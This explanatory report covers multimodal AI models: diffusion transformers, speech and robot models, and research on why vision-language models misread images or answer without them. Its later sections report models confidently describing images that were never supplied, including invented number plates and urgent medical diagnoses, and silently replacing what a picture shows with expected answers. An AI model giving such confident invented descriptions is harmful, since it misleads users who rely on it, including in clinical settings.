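To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise. The model predicts the noise, the program removes part of it, and this step repeats, often dozens or hundreds of times. Many different images fit a very noisy mixture, and the model minimizes its squared error by predicting the average of the noise they imply. The early steps therefore settle the broad layout, and the later steps fill in matching detail.

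Until 2022, the network that predicted the noise was usually a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image and enlarges it again. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) replaced it with DiT, a Transformer based on ViT. An already trained encoder first compresses an image of 256 by 256 pixels into a latent, a grid of 32 by 32 positions with four numbers each. This reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096. DiT cuts the grid into patches of 2 by 2 positions, which gives 256 tokens, and predicts the noise in each. When the noise is gone, another network turns the latent back into pixels.

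The model also needs $t$ and the image category as inputs. Peebles and Xie tried supplying these as extra tokens and through an extra attention step, but the best method was to calculate numbers from them that scale and shift every token's vector. This method also multiplies each stage's output by a factor that starts at zero, much like Flamingo's gates.

FID, the measure of quality, compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real ones, so lower is better. Larger models and smaller patches both lowered it, and the best DiT reached 2.27 on ImageNet, ahead of all earlier diffusion models. This shows that a diffusion model doesn't need the U-Net's built-in assumptions about images. A low FID doesn't show that each picture is correct, because FID describes a whole collection.

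### From categories to written requests

DiT could generate images of only the categories in ImageNet, but later versions accept text. In one design, MMDiT, text and image tokens have separate parameters but share an attention step, according to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025). *Generative Models* lists OpenAI's video generator Sora and the Stable Diffusion 3 series among the systems built on diffusion Transformers.

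Many generators also exaggerate the effect of the request, a method called classifier-free guidance. The model predicts the noise once with the text and once without it, and the program extends the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

If the prediction for one number is 0.2 without the text and 0.3 with it, a strength $s$ of 4 gives 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. The image then follows the request more closely, but generating it takes twice the computation.

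Suppose a student asks for a labelled diagram of the heart, and the generator draws it well but swaps "left ventricle" and "right ventricle". Anatomical diagrams show the heart as if the person were facing the reader, so the left ventricle belongs on the right of the picture. To a beginner, the swapped labels would look more natural than the correct ones. An anatomy teacher would notice the error immediately, but the student who needs the diagram probably wouldn't. Such details have little effect on the training loss. In a 256-by-256-pixel image, a label 60 pixels wide and 12 high covers about 1% of the area, so it accounts for roughly 1% of the numbers in the loss.

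### Video

In a video Transformer of the Sora type, each token is a small block that covers part of the picture over one or more moments, and it needs a position in time as well as in space. Ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second is 240 frames. At DiT's 256 tokens per frame, that makes 61,440 tokens and 3.8 billion pairs to compare, so engineers have to compress time as well as space. If the encoder merges every four frames, there are 15,360 tokens and 236 million pairs, 16 times fewer. *Generative Models* reports that nearly all large image and video generators now work on latents instead of pixels. A subtle error in a video can be confined to a single moment. In a generated lesson on tying a bowline, the rope might pass over itself where it should pass under, and the next frame might show a finished knot anyway. A sailor watching closely could spot this, but a learner might not find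 out until the knot slips.

### Predicting words and removing noise in one model

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, trained a single Transformer to predict text tokens and to remove noise from images. Its loss adds the two objectives from this report, with a constant $\lambda$ to balance them:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{noise}}$$

The patches of an image can all attend to one another, while text tokens attend only to earlier tokens, as in Shukor and colleagues' early-joining models. Restricting the patches to earlier tokens as well made the generated images worse.

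The model writes text until it produces a marker that opens an image. The program then adds patches of pure noise to the sequence, and the model removes the noise over many steps, with each cleaner version overwriting the last. When the picture is finished, the program adds a closing marker, and the model goes back to writing text with the picture in its sequence.

Zhou and colleagues compared this with Chameleon's method of predicting image codes, using the same data and nearly identical image compressors. Transfusion matched Chameleon's image generation with less than a third of the computation, and its captioning with about a fifth. It also needed only 50% to 60% as much computation to predict plain text equally well, which is a little odd because plain text has no image codes. Image codes may have taken up some of Chameleon's capacity, but its Transformer also had changes to keep training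 stable, so the codes may not explain the whole difference.

The largest Transfusion model had 7 billion parameters and trained on a trillion text tokens and a similar number of image patches. On GenEval, which tests whether an image matches the request, it beat the image generators DALL-E 2 and SDXL. Because training combines text and images, the model must use a noised copy of an image to predict the text after it. When the noise hides whether the bananas are green, the model can predict their colour only from its language prior.

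### Speech in, speech out

Besides losing tone of voice, the chain of recogniser, language model and synthesiser from the last section responds slowly. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues put the typical delay at several seconds in *Moshi* (2024), while people in conversation respond after about 230 milliseconds on average. The chain is also designed for speakers who take turns, but 10% to 20% of speaking time in real conversation overlaps.

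Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, is a single model that takes in and produces speech. It starts from a text model with 7 billion parameters and handles three streams at once: codes for the user's voice, codes for its own voice, and text for its own words. Its codec produces 12.5 frames a second with eight codes each, or 100 codes a second, compared with SoundStream's 600. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives the rate as 1,100 bits per second, which works out to 11 bits per code.

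*RetroThinker* (2026) describes how, every 80 milliseconds, the main Transformer takes in all three streams and predicts a text token. A smaller Transformer then uses the main Transformer's output to predict the eight codes for that frame of Moshi's voice, so the main Transformer runs once per frame, not once per code. Because the user's stream never stops, Moshi can process an interruption while it is talking. Its delay is 160 milliseconds, or two frames, in theory and about 200 milliseconds in practice.

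Défossez and colleagues report that predicting the text first made the speech more factual and better worded. Models trained on speech alone had learned grammar but few facts. Other systems also rely on text. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes SpeechGPT, which writes its entire reply before speaking it. This gives the speech a complete script but rules out a quick response.

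However, the text and the voice can disagree. Suppose a nurse asks such a system for a dose, and the text stream contains "fifteen milligrams" while the codes produce something more like "fifty". The text guides the model's choice of codes, but the design doesn't force the two to match. The nurse hears the wrong number in a clear, confident voice, while anyone who later reads the text stream finds the right one. To catch the error, someone would have to know the dose already or run the audio through a separate recogniser. A chain can make the same mistake in its synthesiser, so moving to one model neither creates nor removes the problem.

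### Robot actions as tokens

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) trained vision-language models to write robot movements as text. Each action is eight whole numbers. Three give the change in the hand's position, three the change in its rotation, one the opening of the gripper, and one whether the task is over. Each movement number stands for one of 256 equal bins that span the possible range. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres left or right in one step, each bin is about 0.8 millimetres wide.

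One of the models already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. In another, the 256 least common tokens were reassigned. The input is a camera image and a question about what the robot should do, and the program blocks every output token that isn't a valid action.

Brohan and colleagues mixed the robot examples with ordinary questions and captions from the web, which worked better than robot examples alone. They ran about 6,000 trials. RT-2 could use its knowledge from the web to pick out a rock as an improvised hammer. But its physical skills were limited to those in the robot data, which 13 robots had collected over 17 months in an office kitchen.

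Bins, unlike words, have a physical order, which the usual loss ignores. If the right bin is 128, the loss penalises a given probability on bin 129 just as much as the same probability on bin 250. In the example above, the first error moves the hand 0.8 millimetres too far and the second nearly 10 centimetres. *ActionPiece* (2026) addresses this by training action tokens to preserve physical order. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, was also slow. It produced one to three actions a second, so a hand moving at 20 centimetres a second would travel about 7 to 20 centimetres between decisions.

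### Planning a whole movement

Later models predict a chunk of many actions at once. When actions are encoded as bins, this produces long sequences in which each action is almost the same as the last. *TokenPB* (2026) notes that a model can then get a low loss by copying the most recent token, without learning much about the task.

*FAST* (2025) compresses the chunk first. It uses the cosine transform, also used in JPEG images, to describe each dimension of the movement as a sum of slow and fast waves. Positions of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 5.0, −2.2, 0 and −0.2. These round to 5, −2, 0 and 0, and a text-style tokenizer can merge common combinations into single tokens. Reversing the process gives 1.2, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.8. The movement is still smooth, but it stops slightly short of its target. Finer rounding reduces this error but takes more tokens.

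The π models from the company Physical Intelligence use a method close to diffusion, called flow matching. A small Transformer, the action expert, draws on the vision-language model's keys and values. *AdaVLA* (2026) describes the training: mix the correct chunk of actions $A$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, and have the expert predict the direction from noise to action:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,o)-(A-\epsilon)\rVert^2,\qquad x_\tau=(1-\tau)\epsilon+\tau A$$

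Here $o$ consists of the camera images, the instruction and the robot's current position, and $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. To act, the expert starts from noise and follows its own predictions for a few steps. Each step adds delay, so *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the robot's recent actions instead of noise.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods. It joins a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to an 860-million-parameter action expert. The vision-language model learns by predicting FAST tokens, and the action expert learns by flow matching. The expert produces 50 actions in five steps, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before using a new plan. At 50 actions a second, carrying them out takes at most half a second.

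An image generator can also give π0.7 pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A picture can show how to grip the handle, which the instruction "Open the fridge door" leaves out. These pictures helped the robot follow unusual instructions. But if a picture shows the gripper in slightly the wrong place, the robot may repeat that error when it moves.

Robot models can have something like a language prior, too. If the robots in the training data always did the same thing in a certain scene, the model may ignore the instruction and repeat that action. Ai and colleagues tested this by reversing a familiar job, asking for the rubbish to go in the bin for dishes and the dishes in the rubbish. In the company's own tests, π0.7 followed the reversed instruction much better than its predecessors.

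Newer systems often add a separate model to plan and check the work. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a pair of Google DeepMind models. One moves an entire humanoid robot, while the other breaks the task into steps, tracks progress and retries failed steps. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to be faster and more precise. A general-purpose model can also take over some tasks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) used the older robot model π0.5 for most of a set of simulated chores, but gave 14 to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, which could solve some that π0.5 couldn't.

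A grasp can be off target and still succeed. Suppose a robot grips a full mug a centimetre too far to one side. It lifts the mug off the table, so it rightly passes a check on whether it picked the mug up. The mug then tilts on the way to the sink and spills. Someone nearby would see the spill but might not see what caused it. Ai and colleagues had people mark mistakes such as failed grasps in the training data, but only coarsely, and a poor grip that held could easily go unmarked.

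### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so its sequence resembles text with a very small vocabulary. Meta's ESM models use one token per amino acid and learn by filling in hidden ones, as BERT does with words. Predicting a protein's folded shape takes bigger changes to the Transformer, because amino acids far apart in the chain can end up touching. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 keeps a vector for every pair of amino acids, which makes 160,000 vectors for a chain of 400, and uses them to predict the protein's shape. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, generates the positions of individual atoms by removing noise. Its developers found that it could produce a neat, plausible structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape, and they changed its training to reduce this. A biologist might catch such an error from the model's low confidence score for that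 region or from knowing the protein well, but otherwise finding it may take a laboratory experiment.

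## Why do models misread pictures that people read easily?

A vision-language model can answer a university-level question about a diagram and still miscount a bird's legs. Researchers have proposed four causes: the encoder loses the detail, the language prior outweighs it, the connector fails to match it to the right word, or training has led the model to rely on a different part of the input. One error can have several of these causes, but they call for different remedies. Rewording the question can't recover a detail that never reached the language model, but it may help if the detail arrived and a strong prior expectation outweighed it.

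### Does the encoder lose the detail?

CLIP learns little that captions leave out, so it might give almost the same vector to two photographs of a dog, one facing left and one facing right. In 2024, Tong and colleagues built a test called MMVP from "CLIP-blind" pairs. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes these as images that CLIP represents similarly but other models represent differently. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that people can easily tell the images apart, while models built on CLIP get basic questions about them wrong.

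However, similar vectors may still preserve the detail. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2 apart. If that small difference reliably marks which way the dog is facing, later layers can learn to amplify it. The patch vectors that many vision-language models use may also differ more than these single vectors do.

Simple drawings allow a more direct test, because they require almost no knowledge of the world. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) gave four commercial models a set of such drawings, called BlindTest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

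| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 75.9 | 93.6 | 86.5 | 90.8 |
| Count where two lines cross | 41.6 | 66.9 | 43.4 | 75.4 |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 74.2 | 83.3 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| Count overlapping circles | 41.3 | 20.3 | 29.8 | 66.5 |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.2 | 24.2 | 1.9 | 77.7 |
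| Count nested squares | 55.8 | 87.1 | 65.0 | 92.1 |
| Count rows and columns | 39.6 | 39.4 | 36.2 | 74.3 |
| Count coloured paths on a simple subway map | 53.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 | 58.2 |
| Average | 50.2 | 58.5 | 45.7 | 77.8 |

Random guessing would average 24%, and the researchers expected people to score 100%. The models did worst when shapes were close together or overlapped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for counting circles rose from 66% to 100% when the circles were moved apart. Changing the image size usually made little difference, so low resolution doesn't explain most of these errors.

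In two small open models, the language model received the visual information it needed but failed to turn it into the right answer. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found this by training probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, on the models' image vectors. One model used a CLIP encoder and the other SigLIP. The probes could tell whether two circles overlapped, and how often two lines crossed, with at least 99.47% accuracy both before and after the connector. This counts against the researchers' earlier suspicion that the encoder misses the gap between two circles because it processes the image without the question.

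A probe is trained on thousands of drawings of a single kind, so its success shows that the information is present, not that the language model can readily use it. The size of the language model also matters. On the circled-letter task, a version of LLaVA-OneVision with 72 billion parameters did much better than one with 0.5 billion, although both had the same encoder.

When a chart's lines nearly touch, a cautious user would give the model the chart's data or redraw the chart with more space between the lines. Saving the same chart as a larger file is less likely to help.

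Another cause may be that models favor familiar images, such as the Olympic logo with its five overlapping circles. All four models counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but with six circles, accuracy fell to nearly zero for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five circles, it answered "5" in 99.74% of cases.

### When the picture contradicts the expected answer

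Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of error in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They had an image generator add one leg to pictures of well-known animals, then checked the results by hand. This left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five, each at three image sizes. They asked the models a neutral question, "How many legs does this animal have?"

All five models answered perfectly on a sample of unaltered pictures. On the altered animals, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0%, o4-mini 0.2%, o3 0.9% and GPT-4.1 9.5%. The full test also included logos, flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Average accuracy across the seven kinds of picture was 17%, and 76% of answers were familiar but wrong. People working under a time limit did much better than the models, scoring between about 45% and 96%, though not all of the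 pictures were easy for them.

The encoders seem to have recorded the extra legs, since probes on the encoders of open models could count them with 95% accuracy. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes, lowered the models' accuracy by another two to six points. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%. Someone who needs a count from a photograph could therefore crop it to the things being counted, which leaves less of the scene to suggest a usual answer.

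What models learn from text can't explain all of these errors. In the patterned grids that Vo and colleagues invented for the test, the number of marks per cell follows a regular pattern in all but one cell. When asked about the odd cell, the models were right 22% of the time, and 43% of their answers matched the surrounding pattern. These grids could not have been described in the models' training text, so the answers that matched the pattern must have been based on the rest of the picture.

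Expectations have a weaker effect on colour. Xie and Alanwar tested six open models on photographs in which they had recoloured objects, such as a purple banana. The models named the colour shown in 64% to 79% of the clear pictures. Asking "What color is the banana inside the box?" instead of "What color is the object inside the box?" lowered the probability of the right answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. As the colour faded, naming the object had a larger relative effect in five of the six models.

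A simple calculation shows why fading matters. In the earlier example, the text alone favoured "yellow" over "green" by six to one. If a clear photograph favours green by 20 to 1, green wins by 20/6, or about 3.3 to 1. If a faded photograph favours green by only 4 to 1, yellow wins by 6/4, or 1.5 to 1. This calculation is only an illustration, because a similar one that Xie and Alanwar used to predict the models' answers failed a calibration check. Asking about "the object in the box" is safer than naming the object, especially if the picture is dim or faded.

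### When a concept is missing from the paired training

A multimodal model can fail to name a zebra if the training that joined its image encoder to its language model contained no zebras. This can happen even if the encoder can tell zebras from horses and the language model was trained on plenty of text about zebras. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by removing a few everyday concepts, such as pizza, umbrellas and toothbrushes, from the paired images and text used to train LLaVA-1.5. They replaced its usual CLIP encoder with one trained only to classify photographs, because CLIP had already learned from captions.

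The model trained without these concepts named them in 21.5% of test photographs, while the one trained on the full data named them in 87.3%. In a much smaller captioning model built from GPT-2, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%.

The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it contained the missing word, which makes some failures look worse than they are. For example, LLaVA described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, which is a fair description without the name. But it also called an umbrella a colourful kite, a real misreading that sounds natural in a caption.

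Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose a single matrix $T$ has to turn every image vector $v$ into the matching word vector $w$, and suppose the image vectors happen to satisfy $v_{\text{zebra}}=v_{\text{horse}}+v_{\text{stripes}}$. Multiplying by a matrix preserves sums, so:

$$Tv_{\text{zebra}}=Tv_{\text{horse}}+Tv_{\text{stripes}}=w_{\text{horse}}+w_{\text{stripes}}$$

If $w_{\text{zebra}}$ is something else, no matrix can match all three pairs. Gideoni and colleagues prove that, in general, a matrix that matches every pair exists only if every such relation among the image vectors also holds among the word vectors.

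Real models don't meet this condition. In analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", text models ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, while vision models using pictures of the same concepts did so less than 45% of the time. Similarity scores for pictures can also differ from those for their captions. Two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of −0.06, although their captions were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.97.

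Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the mismatch comes from the data and will persist in larger models. They add that a more complex connector wouldn't remove it, because no connector can recover information that one side lacks. The caption "green", for instance, doesn't give the shade. But a model doesn't need the shade to answer "green", and an approximate match may be enough to name an object. Ordinary paired training did bring recognition of the missing concepts up to 87.3%.

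This mismatch is correlated with other errors. Across 37 LLaVA models that differed only in how their encoders had been trained, those whose image vectors were structured more like the language model's tended to do better on MMVP, simple geometry and altered pictures. There was almost no correlation on two tests of visual reasoning. The study doesn't show that improving the match would fix the errors.

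The experiment with missing concepts has a clearer practical use. A company that wants a model to name its own machine parts should include captioned photographs of them in the training data, even if the model can already discuss the parts in text.

### When training makes one input unnecessary

A model that always answers "yellow" when asked a banana's color is usually right, so training has few errors left to correct. Xie and Alanwar suggest that models generally come to rely on whichever input better predicts the answer and neglect the other.

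The neglected input isn't always the image. VoxParadox, a set of synthetic recordings, includes a young adult's voice saying "I am an elderly adult". Xie and Alanwar report that twelve audio models gave the answer supported by the voice only 6% to 31% of the time, and the one supported by the words 64% of the time. Robot models, as the previous section mentioned, can neglect the instruction instead if the scene already shows which task comes next. In the notation of information theory:

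$$I(A;L\mid V)\le H(L\mid V)$$

The left side measures how much the instruction $L$ adds to what the image $V$ already reveals about the right action $A$. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is, given the image. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too and the instruction adds nothing.

Xie and Alanwar tested this in simulation by giving robots an instruction that belonged to a different task in the same scene. In one set of tasks, a single scene allowed ten different goals, so only the instruction identified the right one. The model OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 97% of the time. In another set, each arrangement of objects had always been paired with one task, and the same kind of model completed the new task at most 1% of the time and usually carried out the old one. In scenes of the second kind,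 the robot model π0.5 completed the new task 28% of the time, the old one 30%, and neither 42%.

The researchers then tried to make the robot neglect its instructions. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each task, so that the robot could learn to use the colour instead of the instruction. When the square and the instruction indicated different tasks, the robot still followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a robot trained without squares. The model had already learned to use instructions, so the squares added no useful information. Which input a model uses therefore depends on what it learned earlier as well as on how well each input predicts the answer.

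Neglect can also be partial. In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar showed six vision-language models a blurred marker on a ruler, along with a sentence that gave a slightly different range for its position. If the errors in both sources follow a bell curve, the ideal weight for the image is

$$w_{\text{image}}=\frac{1/\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{image}}^2+1/\sigma_{\text{text}}^2}$$

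where each $\sigma$ is the typical error of that source. If the image is off by 0.1 and the text by 0.2, the image should get a weight of 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. All six models gave the image more weight when it was clearer. But in a version of the calculation adapted to ranges, their weights changed only 11% to 82% as much as they should have. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were simply the midpoint of the range in the sentence.

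If a user asks a model to read a gauge and adds "it should be around 40", the model may repeat that number, and the user may take it as confirmation. It is therefore better to leave the expected reading out of the question.

### How newer models do

The best recent evidence comes from *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to these tests with 4,500 multiple-choice questions about pictures of unusual but possible scenes. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the leading models answered 114.

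Models don't all give the same answers when they can't see the picture, so the researchers first recorded each model's answers without it and dropped, for that model, any question it got right. They then calculated the prior adherence rate, the percentage of the remaining questions on which the model gave the same answer with the picture as without it.

| Model | Kept its original answer | Answered correctly |
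|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4 | 65.9 |
| InternVL3.5, 38 billion parameters | 30.0 | 63.0 |
| InternVL3.5, 2 billion parameters | 51.5 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 42.7 | 51.3 |

In Ma and colleagues' overall results, larger models were mostly better at resisting their priors, as in the two InternVL3.5 models, although the improvement was less consistent within individual topics. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models are no better at this. Models were most likely to keep their original answers on science and mathematics, and least likely on physical properties. A teacher using a model to copy out pupils' sums should therefore check the wrong answers especially carefully, because the model may correct them without marking the change.

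Scores on simple geometry rose quickly between model generations. Claude 3 Sonnet counted 1.9% of the pentagon drawings correctly and its successor 77.7%, while the average BlindTest score rose from 58.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 72.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Errors in counting the legs of altered animals have been harder to fix. Vo and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Grok-4 had similar problems, and Google's open Gemma 4, from 2026, got only 40.9% right in a later test that mixed altered and ordinary animals. The rates of familiar answers given above, 76% in 2025 and 26% to 30% for the newest models, come from tests with different pictures and answer formats, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress.

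### Do examples help?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran that later test in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Before the real question, they put up to 32 example pictures in the prompt, each with a question and its correct answer. A model asked about a three-legged peacock might first be given a five-legged dog labelled "5" and an ordinary parrot labelled "2". The examples covered the possible answers as evenly as the data allowed, so the model couldn't do well by repeating the most common one.

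The questions were about colour, shape, direction, position and number of legs. The table gives the percentage answered correctly on a mixture of ordinary and altered pictures.

| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.2 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9 | 79.6 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1 | 74.5 |

The examples raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. Learning only the answer format should have helped about equally on both, so the examples seem to have taught more than that. They also shifted the model's attention, for instance from patches associated with "peacock" to patches associated with legs. Blocking patches like the "peacock" ones, without giving any examples, raised Gemma 4's counting score from 40.9%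 to 58.8%.

Vo and colleagues had reported that examples didn't help, and that some models responded by questioning whether the examples were valid. The two studies used different models and different examples. The number of legs may also explain part of the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues found smaller gains for animals with four or five legs, and three quarters of the altered animals in the earlier test had five.

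Examples don't seem to teach a model to count. When Wang and colleagues used plain drawings of 8 to 16 shapes, examples raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15. Examples also lowered the two largest models' counting accuracy on ordinary animals by 6 to 7 points. The smallest models gained little from examples.

Someone checking many similar pictures, such as photographs of road signs, could start the prompt with a few correctly labelled examples, both normal and abnormal. This is worth testing first on pictures with known answers, because the benefit depends on the model and the task.

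### Does longer reasoning help?

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which often helps with mathematics but did little for simple geometry. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 71.6% for a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and 72.8% for the ordinary one. Vo and colleagues found a larger difference on altered chess positions, where the three reasoning models they tested each scored above 26% and the other two scored below 10%. Written steps may suit checking a chessboard square by square better than judging whether two circles touch.

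Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose with longer reasoning to about 40% on a subset of their questions, then fell. They did not control how long the models reasoned about each question, so some of the fall may be because harder questions got longer reasoning. When o4-mini could also use code to crop and zoom, accuracy kept rising with more time, but it used these tools on only 30% of the questions.

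Ma and colleagues compared reasoning with other remedies on Qwen3-VL 8B. The last column gives scores on MMMU-Pro, a version of the university-level test MMMU that leaves out questions a model can answer from text alone.

| Method | Kept its original answer | Answered correctly | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 42.7 | 51.3 | 55.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 47.7 | 43.1 | not given |
| Instruction to focus on the image | 40.6 | 53.0 | not given |
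| More attention to the image, less weight on the text-only prediction | 39.0 | 55.2 | not given |
| Training that penalises text-only answers | 32.1 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Training on unusual facts | 35.1 | 59.0 | 56.8 |

Step-by-step reasoning made this model more likely to keep its original answer. As Ma and colleagues report, Xu and colleagues found in 2026 that long reasoning reduces attention to the image and increases hallucination. This may be because each step adds text for the next one to build on. If the first step is "a peacock has two legs", the later steps can be logical and still reach the wrong number of legs.

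In the same year, Han and colleagues found that priors help with questions that need reasoning but hurt when the task is only to see what is there. A user with a photograph of a medicine label could therefore first ask for just the printed dose, without an explanation, and check the answer against the label. The model's prior knowledge is useful for the separate question of whether that dose is normal.

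Developers face the same trade-off when they retrain a model. Penalising answers that a model would give from text alone produced the highest accuracy on the unusual pictures, but lowered the MMMU-Pro score by 14 points. Ma and colleagues instead propose finding a model's strongest expectations and training it on sentences that describe real exceptions to them. This method improved accuracy on the unusual pictures slightly less and left the MMMU-Pro score intact, but the model still gave its original answer on more than a third of the questions where the picture contradicted it.

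## Do test scores show that a model looked at the picture?

Developers usually measure how well a model understands pictures by counting its correct answers to a fixed set of questions. But a model can answer correctly without using the picture, like the model that calls every banana yellow. According to the commentary *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), researchers found in 2017 that a model that couldn't see the pictures correctly answered 67% of the yes-or-no questions in one set. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford tested recent leading models in a similar way.

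### Describing pictures that aren't there

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and circuit diagrams, and sent them to the models without any pictures. The models often responded with a mirage, which is a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. Every leading model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average across the categories.

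Many of the descriptions were specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. It reported diseases more often than normal findings, and urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses.

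The rate depends heavily on the prompt. A standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised it to 90–100% for most models. For the diagnoses, the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached. Models pointed out the missing picture more often in chat apps than through programming interfaces, but mentioning an attachment largely removed this difference.

GPT-5 judged the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed uncertainty. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used two automatic judges, and both overestimated the mirage rate compared with human labels. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though the number plate and the tissue slides are clear enough examples.

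### Six tests without their pictures

In a second experiment, Asadi and colleagues gave four models six published tests, with and without the images or video frames. The tests covered university subjects, videos, radiology, microscopy and general medicine. The researchers then calculated a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}\times100\%$$

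The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Scores for the individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical tests were at the upper end.

The prompts still included instructions to use the image. The multiple-choice prompts also required exactly one answer, so a model that might otherwise have pointed out the missing picture had to choose an option. The score therefore measures how well a model can answer from the text alone, not whether it would point out that the picture is missing.

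The prompts also named the test. Naming it was enough to raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on the two tests where the researchers checked this effect. They suspect that models have learned the patterns of published tests, and perhaps some of the questions, from their training data.

### Subtracting lucky guesses

The mirage score gives credit for guessing. Suppose a model scores 60% with the images and 45% without them on questions with four options. The mirage score is 45/60, or 75%. But random guessing would score 25%, so the model is 35 points above chance with the images and 20 points above chance without them. It has kept 20/35, or 57%, of its accuracy above chance. In general, with chance accuracy $c$:

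$$\text{share kept above chance}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}-c}{\text{accuracy with images}-c}$$

The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%. A model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 71%, although it has kept none of its accuracy above chance. All the questions in the radiology test, VQA-RAD, are yes-or-no.

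Asadi and colleagues give enough figures to make the correction for three models on three tests. Each question has four options in MMMU-Pro (university subjects) and five in MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy). All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
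| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |

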